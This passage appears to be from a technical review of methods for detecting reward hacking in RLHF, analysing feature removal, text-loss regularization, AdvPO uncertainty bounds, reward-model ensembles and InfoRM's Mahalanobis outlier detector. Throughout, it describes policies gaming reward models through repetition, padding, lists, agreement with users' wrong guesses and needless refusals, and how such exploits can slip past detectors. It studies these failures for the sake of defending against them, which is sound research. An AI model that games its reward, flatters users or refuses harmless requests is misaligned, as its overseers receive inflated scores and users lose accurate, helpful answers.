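In a further experiment, they used distance in a reward model's features to filter out responses while training a policy. They grouped the embeddings of labelled responses around a few central points and discarded any new response that lay farther than a fixed threshold from all of these points. The resulting policy won 62.5 percent of comparisons against the model it started from, compared with 57.3 percent for ordinary training and 54.3 percent for discarding the same number of responses at random. The filter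 also helped at every other threshold they tried, although the strictest discarded nearly half of the responses.

So distance in these features does carry some useful information about which scores to trust. But the experiment does not show what kind of responses were discarded. A filter that removed garbled or off-topic text could improve the policy by this much and still let through every fluent exploit.

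### Editing a feature out of the embedding

Removing a feature from the embedding by hand is a more direct test of whether the network kept it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, four of them recent and strong and one an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. For length, they averaged the embeddings of wordy correct answers and of concise correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from every embedding $h$ before the output layer scored it:

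$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the edit changes the scores as expected, the embedding must have contained the feature and the output layer must have used it.

The edit reduced the length bias in both models. One of the recent models, from the Allen Institute for AI, preferred a correct arithmetic solution to an incorrect one 81.2 percent of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2 percent of the time when it was wordy. The edit raised the second figure to 75.5 percent and left the first almost unchanged. The DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, performing at chance when the correct solution was concise and choosing it 83.7 percent of the time when it was wordy. The edit reduced the latter figure to chance.

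Hedging gave a similar result. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After they removed the direction for hedging, no model lost more than 2 points. They also reduced a bias towards answers in particular positions in a list, though less consistently.

The results for length also bear on the argument from incentives, because the networks kept a feature that added little to their accuracy. The developers of the four recent models had curated their training data to remove any preference for longer responses, but a linear classifier could still separate wordy from concise answers in those models' embeddings with an AUROC of at least 0.996. Removing the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Length is an easy case,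 though, because a language model has to track the position of each token to process text.

The results are worse for correctness, the feature that matters most for the detector. The experimenters added a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is 12", to questions that the reward model had answered correctly without it. When the guess was wrong, the models still gave a higher score to the response that agreed with it 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement did not fix this. On one set of questions, it reduced the Allen Institute model's agreement with wrong guesses only from 55.4 to 52.4 percent, while agreement with right guesses fell from 78.0 to 19.6 percent.

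Fein and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on response embeddings to distinguish agreement with a wrong guess from agreement with a right one. The AUROC was 0.491, 0.566, 0.606, 0.613 and 0.771 in the five models, so in four of them the classifier could barely separate the two. This test is close to the case the objection describes, because the two kinds of response are equally agreeable but differ in whether the guess they agree with is right.

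It is the best candidate for a lost feature in these studies, but the evidence does not prove that the feature was lost. The experimenters did not run the same classifier on the language models that the reward models were built from, so the information may have been just as hard to read before preference training. A nonlinear classifier might also have found more of the information.

One Llama-based Skywork model had an AUROC of only 0.613, yet it favored right guesses 89 percent of the time and wrong ones 31 percent of the time. Its scores must therefore depend at least partly on whether a guess is right.

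The cancellation argument suggests how both results can hold. A right guess and a wrong guess make two different prompts, so the loss compares agreeing with disagreeing separately for each guess and never directly compares agreeing with the right guess to agreeing with the wrong one. The network can get each comparison right while its embeddings also vary between prompts in ways the loss does not restrain. A classifier that pools responses from all prompts then has to find a small difference amid that variation, as does a Mahalanobis detector fitted to all the training embeddings. A detector could avoid some of this variation by comparing several responses to the same prompt, but this would not help if the policy produced the same exploit every time.

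### Training the network to keep predicting text

If preference training can damage what a network learned in pretraining, one could make it go on practising the old task. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed this as a way to make reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data. They keep the original layer for predicting the next token alongside the new scoring head, so that both read the same internal activations, and train the network on a combined loss:

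$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In the second, $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the text layer gives to the preferred response, so the loss falls as the network gets better at predicting that response. For any response of ordinary length, the logarithm of this probability is far below zero, so the formula is almost the same as the standard text-prediction loss multiplied by $\beta$. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 0.1 by default. With these values, a response with a log-probability of −200 adds about 0.2 to the total, which is enough to matter beside a preference loss that starts near 0.69.

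They also tried two versions that train the text layer to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. All three versions performed about equally well with plenty of training data, but the simple one above did best with less data.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B when tested on HHH-Alignment. This is a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from a different source than the training data. In the "frozen" version, training updated only the scoring head.

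| Training comparisons | Frozen network (%) | Ordinary training (%) | With the text loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary training did worse on this test than freezing the pretrained features, although it did better on data similar to its training data. This is some evidence that preference training can damage useful features. But the two methods did equally well on a second unfamiliar test, and with more data ordinary training did better on both. Adding the text loss helped at every dataset size. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a much larger dataset, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, from 84.7 to 87.0 percent.

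The text loss also reduced reward hacking. Yang and colleagues optimized policies against the reward models they had trained, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. When policies were trained with reinforcement learning against ordinary reward models, the stand-in's scores soon began to fall while the ordinary models' scores kept rising. With the text loss, both scores rose together. However, the stand-in was trained on the same collection of preference data, so the experiment could not reveal exploits that both models would overrate.

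The text loss may produce some of these gains by teaching the model what good responses look like, rather than by preserving pretrained features. If it worked only by preserving those features, training on general text should help at least as much as training on the preferred responses. General text did about as well with 400,000 comparisons, but with 40,000 it led to a score of 74.5 percent on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7 percent for the preferred responses.

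MRMBench offers a rough check on what the embeddings retain. Huo and colleagues tested three reward models from this family, built on LLaMA 3 8B, which averaged between 75.8 and 76.1 percent accuracy over the six properties. FsfairX, which had no text loss, averaged 76.4 percent. The three models also scored slightly lower than FsfairX on harmlessness, the only property that the benchmark measures well. The text loss therefore did not make these features easier to read from the embeddings.

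The text loss also has no direct effect on the embedding that most detectors use. The model predicts each token of a response from the activations at earlier positions, but these detectors take the embedding at the last token, where reward models usually compute the score and there is no next token to predict. The loss can affect that embedding only through weights that all positions share.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Huo and colleagues tested whether the text loss improves novelty detection. They measured how accurately the models rank or classify responses and how good the resulting policies are. A reward model can improve on all of these measures while its embeddings place exploits no farther from good answers than before. Testing novelty detection would take fairly little work. According to Yang and colleagues, FsfairX and their 8-billion-parameter model share a base network and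 training data, so one could fit the same Mahalanobis detector to both and compare how well each separates known exploits from good answers.

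## Uncertainty computed from a reward model's last layer

In adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), Zhang and colleagues use last-layer embeddings to steer a policy away from unfamiliar responses during training. The method improved their policies, but its proof leaves out the part of the error that a dropped feature would cause.

### An interval around each score

AdvPO gives every response an uncertainty computed from its last-layer embedding $e$:

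$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, preferred or rejected. The small constant $\lambda$ makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall width. Zhang and colleagues intend $U$ as a confidence interval, so the true reward probably lies within about $U$ of the score. A finite set of comparisons leaves the right weights for the reward model's head somewhat uncertain. If the training embeddings extend far along a direction, the data determine the weight for that direction well. If a response's embedding extends in a direction the data hardly cover, its score depends on a poorly determined weight, so its $U$ is large.

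*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020), whose proof AdvPO adapts, calls an expression like this square root a Mahalanobis norm. If the training embeddings average zero and $\lambda$ is negligible, $M$ is the covariance matrix times the number $n$ of training responses, and $U$ is the Mahalanobis distance times $b/\sqrt{n}$. The embedding in the running example keeps only how well supported a response sounds, so the good answer at (2, 2) and the exploit at (2, −2) both get $U = 2b/\sqrt{n}$.

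$U$ is measured from the origin and Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so the two can disagree when embeddings do not average zero, as real ones may not. Suppose the data consist of 100 comparisons in which every preferred response has the embedding (3, 1) and every rejected one has (3, −1). The first coordinate indicates whether the response is a sincere attempt at the task. An insincere response at (0, 1) has a very large Mahalanobis distance, even with a small constant added to each variance, because the first coordinate never varies in training. But with $\lambda = 1$, $U$ is only $0.07b$ for this response, compared with $0.10b$ for an ordinary preferred one. This is reasonable for a confidence interval, since a weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the score, however uncertain the weight is. But it means $U$ can fall when a response lacks something that all the training responses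 had.

The matrix $M$ also makes the weight on sincerity look well determined, although comparisons between equally sincere responses carry no information about it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes a version that avoids this by taking the difference between the two embeddings in each pair and summing the outer products of these differences. Here the difference is always (0, 2). For the gap between the insincere response and an ordinary preferred one, the square root is 3 with this matrix and 0.07 with AdvPO's. For the gap between ordinary preferred and rejected responses, it is 0.10 with this matrix and 0.14 with AdvPO's, so the insincere response stands out as unusual only with the matrix of differences.

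### The remainder that the formula omits

In this example the embedding kept the missing quality. If it had dropped sincerity altogether, no choice of matrix would help, and the proof shows where the resulting error goes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a network of unlimited width and with high probability,

$$|r^* - \hat r| \le U + \text{constant},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned score. They begin by splitting the true reward into two terms:

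$$r^*(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top \phi^* + \phi_0^\top\, \nabla_w e(x,y;w_0)\,(w^*-w_0).$$

The first term is linear in the embedding, with $\phi^*$ as the ideal weights for the head. The other term, the remainder, corrects for the rest of the network not having its ideal weights $w^*$. It includes the weights before training, $\phi_0$ for the head and $w_0$ for the rest of the network.

The linear term leads to $U$. If $\hat\phi$ is the learned head, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

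$$|e^\top(\phi^*-\hat\phi)| \le \|\phi^*-\hat\phi\|_M \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e} \le b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},$$

where $b$ limits how far the learned head can be from the ideal one. For the remainder, Zhang and colleagues show only that it cannot exceed some fixed size. They call this limit a constant and leave it out of $U$, on the grounds that a constant makes no difference when one compares responses.

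The limit is the same for every response, but the remainder varies because it contains a gradient that depends on $x$ and $y$. If correctness is the true reward in the running example, the best linear prediction from an embedding that keeps only $a$ is $0.9a$, which gives 1.8 for both the good answer and the exploit. The remainder is 0.2 for the good answer and −3.8 for the exploit. A constant of 3.8 bounds the size of both remainders, and omitting it makes the two scores look equally reliable. More data of the same kind would shrink $U$ towards zero for both responses, but the exploit would still be overrated by 3.8.

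Xu and colleagues treated the remainder more cautiously. They studied contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Their version of the split holds for the finite set of options that the algorithm will be offered. Their limit on the remainder depends on how far the network's outputs are from the true rewards of those options, and their final result keeps a term for this error. A policy's responses don't come from a set fixed in advance, and a developer is trying to find out how far their scores are from the true rewards.

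Their algorithm can also recover from a missing feature, because it favours uncertain options, observes their true rewards, and retrains the network, which it did every 100 rounds in the experiments. AdvPO steers the policy away from uncertain responses and keeps the reward model fixed, so policy training cannot restore a feature that the embedding lacks at the start.

The more recent theory in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly assumes that the true reward is linear in the embedding. The paper justifies this partly by noting that many reward models are linear layers on top of pretrained language models. This architecture makes the learned score linear in the embedding, but the quality of a response could still depend on something the embedding lacks.

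The theorem also assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward. If raters went by polish alone, the "true reward" in the theorem would be polish. The remainder could then be zero and $U$ could be an accurate guide to what raters would prefer, while polished exploits went unpenalized. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, which can arise even when the reward model fits the preference data well. A confidence interval for the head's weights does not account for that kind of error.

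### Reasons to trust the embedding

AdvPO works as intended if the embedding is rich enough to keep the remainder small. Zhang and colleagues rely on pretraining to provide such an embedding and treat only the head as strictly tied to the preference data. They cite two lines of experiments in support. In one, retraining only the last layer of a network on a small dataset without a misleading correlation made the network much less dependent on that correlation. In the other, a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels still classified well once researchers had fitted a new head to the correct labels.

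These results count against the objection from feature collapse, because useful features can survive training on labels that do not favour them. But the experimenters needed better labels to find those features, and AdvPO has only the original preference data. Also, a feature that a new head could use may still have little effect on a sum over 4,096 dimensions.

*RewardUQ* gives some evidence on how much pretraining supplies by itself. It tested two methods that leave the embedding fixed: a linear head with Bayesian uncertainty and an ensemble of small network heads. Both did much better on embeddings from Skywork reward models, which had already been tuned on about 26 million comparisons, than on embeddings from the general Qwen3 models. With the general models, they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. So pretraining alone had not put the information needed to predict preferences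 into a form these heads could use well. But the study ranked methods on confident, correct predictions of preferences and did not train policies. Preference training is most likely to keep the features that help predict preferences, so the result shows little about features that would expose an exploit.

### A test with a known true reward

To check $U$ against real errors, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons used to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with 30 percent of the pairs deliberately mislabelled. They then optimized a policy against the smaller model for 1,500 steps, with no penalty for drifting from the initial policy, and recorded both models' scores and $U$ every ten steps. They ran the experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit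 posts.

$U$ increased as the gap between the smaller model's score and the gold score widened. Zhang and colleagues compared $U$ with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are roughly the size of one larger model. On the summaries, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five small models instead of three. They suspect that the small models had learned the preferences poorly.

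Both $U$ and the gap tended to grow during training, so their association could partly reflect time. A comparison on the summaries suggests that time doesn't fully explain the association. Between steps 100 and 500, while the two scores still agreed, the uncertainty from a Gaussian process applied to the same embeddings rose sharply, but $U$ did not.

The test favoured $U$ in two other ways. Mislabelled comparisons make the head's weights uncertain, which is the kind of error $U$ measures. The gold model was a preference-trained network from the same family of language models, so the test could not detect exploits that both models would overrate.

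### Effects on the policy

AdvPO does not subtract $U$ from each response's score. Instead, it trains the policy against the least favourable head within the confidence region. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as answers that raters preferred. The worst head lowers the policy's average lead in score over the references by

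$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, because the length of an average vector is never more than the average of the lengths. If half of the responses move in one direction and half move equally far in the opposite direction, the average does not move, so the penalty is zero. They regard lower pessimism as an advantage, since heavy penalties can prevent the policy from improving. But it also makes AdvPO less sensitive to rare exploits, because an exploit that is one response in a hundred has only a hundredth of the weight in the average.

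They also trained policies with reward models based on real human comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair of the resulting responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins, losses (%) | Summaries: wins, losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $U$ on each response, against ordinary training | 33.5, 27.0 | 50, 30 |
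| Penalty of $U$ on each response, against a penalty from three 3B models | 39.5, 31.0 | 64, 26 |
| AdvPO, against ordinary training | 31.0, 20.0 | 75, 18 |
| AdvPO, against ordinary training with references | 35.5, 25.0 | 55, 39 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without references | 36.5, 30.5 | 74, 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but on the summaries much of its advantage came from the reference responses. Without them, it lost by 74 to 17, and when ordinary training also used them, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16. The results in the first row, which isolate the effect of $U$ as a penalty on single responses, are positive but modest. The dialogue result is based on only 200 prompts and amounts to 67 wins and 54 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

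These judgements are more informative about exploits than the gold score, because people and GPT-4 can notice faults that the reward models miss. But they do not show which faults the penalty prevented. Zhang and colleagues chose $b$ to keep $U$ stable late in training while the policy still scored well on the reward model. An exploit that raised the score without moving the embedding away from the training data would meet both criteria.

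### More damage at a smaller distance

A distance penalty is useful only if policies that exploit the reward model produce more distant responses. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite pattern in a small experiment. They trained three versions of a Qwen3-14B policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version used a different value of $\beta$, the constant that sets how strongly this training holds the policy to its starting point. They then adapted each version to school arithmetic problems by maximizing the average score of three small reward models.

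Damage is how much more the reward models' score grew than actual accuracy did, each relative to its starting value, summed over the run. Distance is the cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors) between a response's embedding in one of the reward models and the average embedding of a sample of training responses.

| $\beta$ | Damage | Distance to training data | Disagreement among reward models |
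|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | in between | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

The most damaged version was closest to the training data, and the reward models disagreed about it the most. If this held in general, a penalty on distance would be smallest for the worst policy, while a penalty on disagreement would at least be larger for that policy than for the others.

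But this evidence is weak. With three conditions, a random ordering would match the order of $\beta$ exactly one time in six, so the reported significance level of below 0.05 is not credible. The three versions also differed during adaptation, because a larger $\beta$ also meant a stronger penalty for drift at that stage. According to their outline of the procedure, Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before adaptation began, so the figures describe where each policy started. The exploits it later found could have been much farther away.

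Cosine distance to a single average is also crude because it ignores the embedding's length and how much embeddings vary in each direction. A response could therefore be close by this measure and still have a large Mahalanobis distance.

The measure of damage also has problems. The gap between the two relative scores was negative for most of each run, and for the smallest $\beta$ it reached about −3 million. Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative gap as the reward models overestimating performance, but by their definition it means that accuracy had grown more than the score. The extreme value probably comes from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. A policy that got none of the first test questions right and about 36 percent of a later set right would produce a gap roughly this large. The damage figures add up only the positive stretches of the gap and may be on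 very different scales.

Sahoo and colleagues also contradict themselves about the distance. They report in the abstract and the measurements that the most conservative policy's responses are closer to the training data, but in the introduction, discussion and conclusion they explain the damage by saying that these responses lie outside it. Their proposed cause is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's output less varied. This also has little support, since the three policies' word choices were almost equally random before adaptation.

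### Ensembles with shared features

The main alternative to computing uncertainty from one embedding is to measure disagreement among several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, varying only the head's starting weights and the order of the data. They scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or by their average minus a multiple of their variance. Judged by a gold reward model, both rules practically eliminated overoptimization when the policy's output was the best of many sampled responses. With reinforcement learning, eliminating it also required a small penalty for drift from the starting policy.

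Whether an ensemble can detect a feature that one reward model has dropped depends on what its members share. In the cheapest design, several linear heads read the embedding from one frozen network. Head $k$ gives the score $w_k^\top e$, so the variance of the scores is

$$e^\top C e,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. This has the same form as $U^2$, with $C$ in place of $b^2M^{-1}$. If a good answer and an exploit have the same embedding, every head gives them the same score, and the heads disagree about both to the same extent. Replacing the linear heads with small networks changes nothing, because these also receive only the embedding.

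Such heads can still disagree a great deal. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, trained on one frozen Gemma model. The variance of their scores averaged more than 4 on each of four sets of test responses. Large disagreement therefore doesn't show that an ensemble has the features it needs. It may not even reflect doubt about which response is better, because adding a constant to all of one member's scores increases the variance without changing that member's preferences. *RewardUQ* therefore recommends training each member to keep its scores centred on zero. The loss that Sahoo and colleagues give for their reward models has no term for this, so some of the disagreement in their results may be arbitrary.

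When training changes the whole network, each ensemble member has its own embedding, and the members could drop different features. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested such an ensemble. They fine-tuned copies of one language model on comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new head and a different random sample of the data. They used labels from another reward model so that they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Using disagreement to choose which new comparisons to label was also no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and suggest pretraining several.

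Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five networks five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on responses selected for a high score. When one model's scores were used to select the best of many responses, models from the same pretrained network also rated that response too highly, while models from other pretrained networks rated it significantly lower. Ensemble members that share a pretrained network thus share many of its errors, and this was also true of larger models.

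Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest of these reward models were used to choose among summaries, the chosen summaries beat the policy's ordinary output 90 percent of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3 percent with members that shared a network, and 85.3 percent with a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues criticize methods like AdvPO on similar grounds, because an interval calculated from a finite set of comparisons does not include uncertainty about the representation learned in pretraining. They also measured more reward hacking with a judge model that had not been trained on the same preference data than with one that had, which is another reason for caution about tests that use a gold reward model.

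*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that fits this pattern, in which ensembles that adjust the network through small added matrices resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. But Zhang and colleagues also compared AdvPO with a five-member ensemble that used added matrices, and AdvPO won by 65.5 to 19 percent on dialogue and 84 to 16 percent on summaries. Giving each member its own adjustments is evidently not enough to make an ensemble work well.

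Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed on some exploits, because all five members rewarded them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

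No rule for combining the scores can correct an error that every member makes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are all limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the members' scores and a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest. If all the members give the same score $r$, the formula returns $r$ for every value of $\beta$. Partial disagreement is also hard to measure with few members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five scores has a typical relative error of about 71 percent.

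Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members agreed because the policy had moved far from the training data, where all of them extrapolated in the same wrong way. They recommend methods that account for distance from the training data. Such methods could detect the long summaries even when using a reward model's own features. Fein and colleagues could predict length almost perfectly from the embeddings of the recent reward models they tested, so a summary twice the usual length might well stand out. Individual lists are harder to detect because about one in twelve training responses was already a list. The change in their frequency would show up only when many responses are compared with the training data.

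## A compressed reward model in which exploits stand out

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model trained to discard information. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a longer paper by largely the same researchers, finds that exploits lie far from ordinary responses in this model's embedding, with four language models and fifteen sets of prompts. This is the strongest evidence against the objection from feature collapse, which predicts that a distance detector will miss exploits when the reward model has lost features. However, the exploits covered are mostly conspicuous ones, such as repetition and needless refusals.

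### A price on information

InfoRM places a narrow layer between the language model and the score. For each of 128 or 256 dimensions, this layer turns the usual last-layer activations into a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. The embedding is a random draw around the means,

$$s_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is standard normal noise, and a small network converts $s$ into a score. The noise limits what the embedding can convey. If the means of two responses differ by much less than the spread, the scoring network can hardly tell the responses apart.

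Training aims to maximize

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ stands for the responses being compared, $S$ for their embeddings and $Y$ for the rater's choice. $I(S;Y)$ is the information that the embeddings carry about the choice. $I(X;S\mid Y)$ is the information they carry about the responses beyond what the choice already reveals, and $\beta$ sets the price of that extra information.

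Neither quantity is practical to compute for a large network, so the designers optimize a bound on the whole expression. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss takes the place of $I(S;Y)$. In place of the extra information, they charge each response for how far its noise distribution is from a standard normal:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_k \big(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\big).$$

A dimension with mean 0 and spread 1 for every response incurs no penalty but carries no information. To carry a feature, the mean has to vary between responses and the spread has to shrink. Suppose the spread is 0.5 and the means vary just enough to keep the dimension's total variance at 1. The average penalty is then 0.69 nats, or one bit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the setting that worked best, this adds 0.14 to the loss for each comparison of two responses. Guessing the rater's choice at random gives a loss of 0.69, so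 a feature has to improve the predictions quite a lot to lower the total loss at that precision. Encoding correctness that raters never noticed would add to the penalty without improving the predictions.

The theorem about domain features described earlier derives this kind of compression from assumptions about ordinary training, whereas InfoRM imposes it directly. The compression does not seem to have made the reward models less accurate. InfoRM and ordinary reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, and InfoRM was more accurate on less familiar tests. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions.

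| Base model | RewardBench: ordinary, InfoRM (%) | TruthfulQA: ordinary, InfoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.9, 68.7 | 40.6, 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9, 71.2 | 44.0, 45.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0, 72.1 | 47.9, 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3, 78.5 | 53.9, 54.5 |

The TruthfulQA figures rose with compression, though only slightly for the most accurate model. This suggests that compression did not remove the networks' information about truth.

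InfoRM also resisted reward hacking in a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. Miao and colleagues trained reward models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the larger model's choices, and in one version they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When they optimized a policy against an ordinary reward model, the true reward eventually fell while the learned score rose, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising. This result does not depend on distances in InfoRM's embedding, so it is separate evidence that compression can make a score harder to exploit.

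### From distance to a share of outliers

The detector measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from those it gave before reinforcement learning. It fits a mean and covariance to the embeddings of the earlier responses, then computes each new response's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. If the initial embeddings are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance of a response from the same distribution follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. In 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only one percent of the time. The detector flags any response whose squared distance exceeds that threshold. The share of flagged responses, which should be about one percent for an unchanged policy, indicates how far the policy has drifted.

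Most of the earlier proposals used a different reference set, measuring distance from the reward model's own training data. A response can be unusual for the initial policy and still resemble many responses that raters compared. In the main experiments, the initial policies were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the preference data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The detector therefore flags a change in the policy, whether or not the reward model was trained on similar responses.

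The same distance $D$ provides a penalty during training. The policy maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(x,y),$$

with $\gamma$ also set to 0.1. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* justifies this by an argument much like the one behind AdvPO, with the same assumption that the true reward is linear in the embedding. The argument also treats the two responses in a comparison as independent draws from the initial policy, although they answer the same prompt.

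The penalty is much larger for extreme responses than for moderately unusual ones. In 128 dimensions, an ordinary response lies at a distance of about 11.3. Shifting it by six standard deviations in one direction raises the distance to about 12.8, which lowers the reward by only 0.15 points. A shift of 60 standard deviations lowers it by about 5 points.

### Where the exploits lay

To find exploits, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of common patterns and asked whether each response from the optimized policy showed any of them. They then plotted the distances of initial responses, normal optimized responses and exploits. The exploits lay much farther out than the normal responses, which stayed close to the initial ones. This held for all four base models and fifteen sets of prompts, including general instructions, safety questions and questions with false premises.

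In a comparison using Llama 2 and one set of instructions, only Mahalanobis distance separated exploits from other responses. The Euclidean distances of exploits and other responses overlapped heavily, and the cosine distances of all the groups clustered near zero. The exploits must therefore have differed from ordinary responses partly in directions where ordinary responses hardly vary.

This suggests how a network trained to discard features can still reveal exploits. The penalty on information applies only to the responses in the preference data. A dimension that is almost constant across those responses incurs little penalty, but it can change a great deal when the network processes the same paragraph repeated ten times, because training does not determine how it behaves on such text. The Mahalanobis distance then magnifies the change, as it did with low-variance features in Kamoi and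 Kobayashi's classifier.

Compression could also help by removing irrelevant variation. For exploits shifted by six standard deviations in one direction, Balachandran's formula for the AUROC of a distance detector gives about 0.61 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.92 in 128. This gain depends on whether the 128-dimensional embedding preserves the shift.

According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, exploits stand out in this way only in InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model, the embeddings were more scattered and some outliers were normal responses. This gives the objection some support, since most developers would apply a detector to an ordinary reward model. But the evidence for the contrast is a pair of t-SNE plots. The t-SNE method draws high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it does not preserve larger distances. A point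 that looks isolated in the plot may therefore not have an unusually large Mahalanobis distance. Comparing the AUROC of the same Mahalanobis detector in both networks would be much better evidence.

It is also unclear which part of InfoRM makes exploits stand out. Miao and colleagues varied the strength of the information penalty and the number of dimensions, and exploits appeared as outliers at every setting. Even weak compression may be enough. Or the narrow layer may be mainly responsible, in which case an ordinary reward model with a 128-dimensional layer and no information penalty would reveal exploits about as well. Training one would settle the question with little compute.

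### Exploits that were not on the list

GPT-4 judged whether each response was an exploit, answering yes, no or invalid without seeing a reference answer. Under its instructions, a response counted as an exploit if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

These faults are conspicuous in the published examples. When asked about Christmas traditions, one policy gave a sensible list and then kept adding good wishes and encouragement to "stay curious". When asked what soil suits a cactus, another answered the question, then discussed bringing the plant indoors and gave steps for moving it outside. A network can detect that these answers differ from the initial policy's without any information about botany.

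In the running example, such exploits resemble the response at (6, 0), which has an extreme value on a feature the reward model keeps. The response at (2, −2) is badly wrong but sounds no better supported than many good answers, and GPT-4's list has no category for it. If a policy produced many responses like the one at (2, −2) and they landed among the initial ones, the experiment would record them as normal responses in the normal place, which would look like a success for the detector.

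In a sample answer about how people discovered that the Earth is round, the policy trained with the researchers' method repeated the popular myth that the medieval Church believed the Earth was flat. It also offered Copernicus's proposal that the Sun is at the centre as evidence about the Earth's shape. The accompanying comment describes this answer as the most comprehensive and informative of the answers. The initial policy's answer also contained historical mistakes, so optimization may not have caused these. Still, an evaluation that praises such an answer would be unlikely to detect it if optimization made errors of this kind more common.

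The detector's performance in practice also depends on a "locality-preserving" mapping, which the researchers apply to the embeddings before computing the share of outliers. They say it makes exploits easier to distinguish. If they fitted it to the initial and optimized responses together, the exploits could have helped determine the directions that separate them from other responses. Choosing directions this way helped considerably in the ImageNet experiments described earlier.

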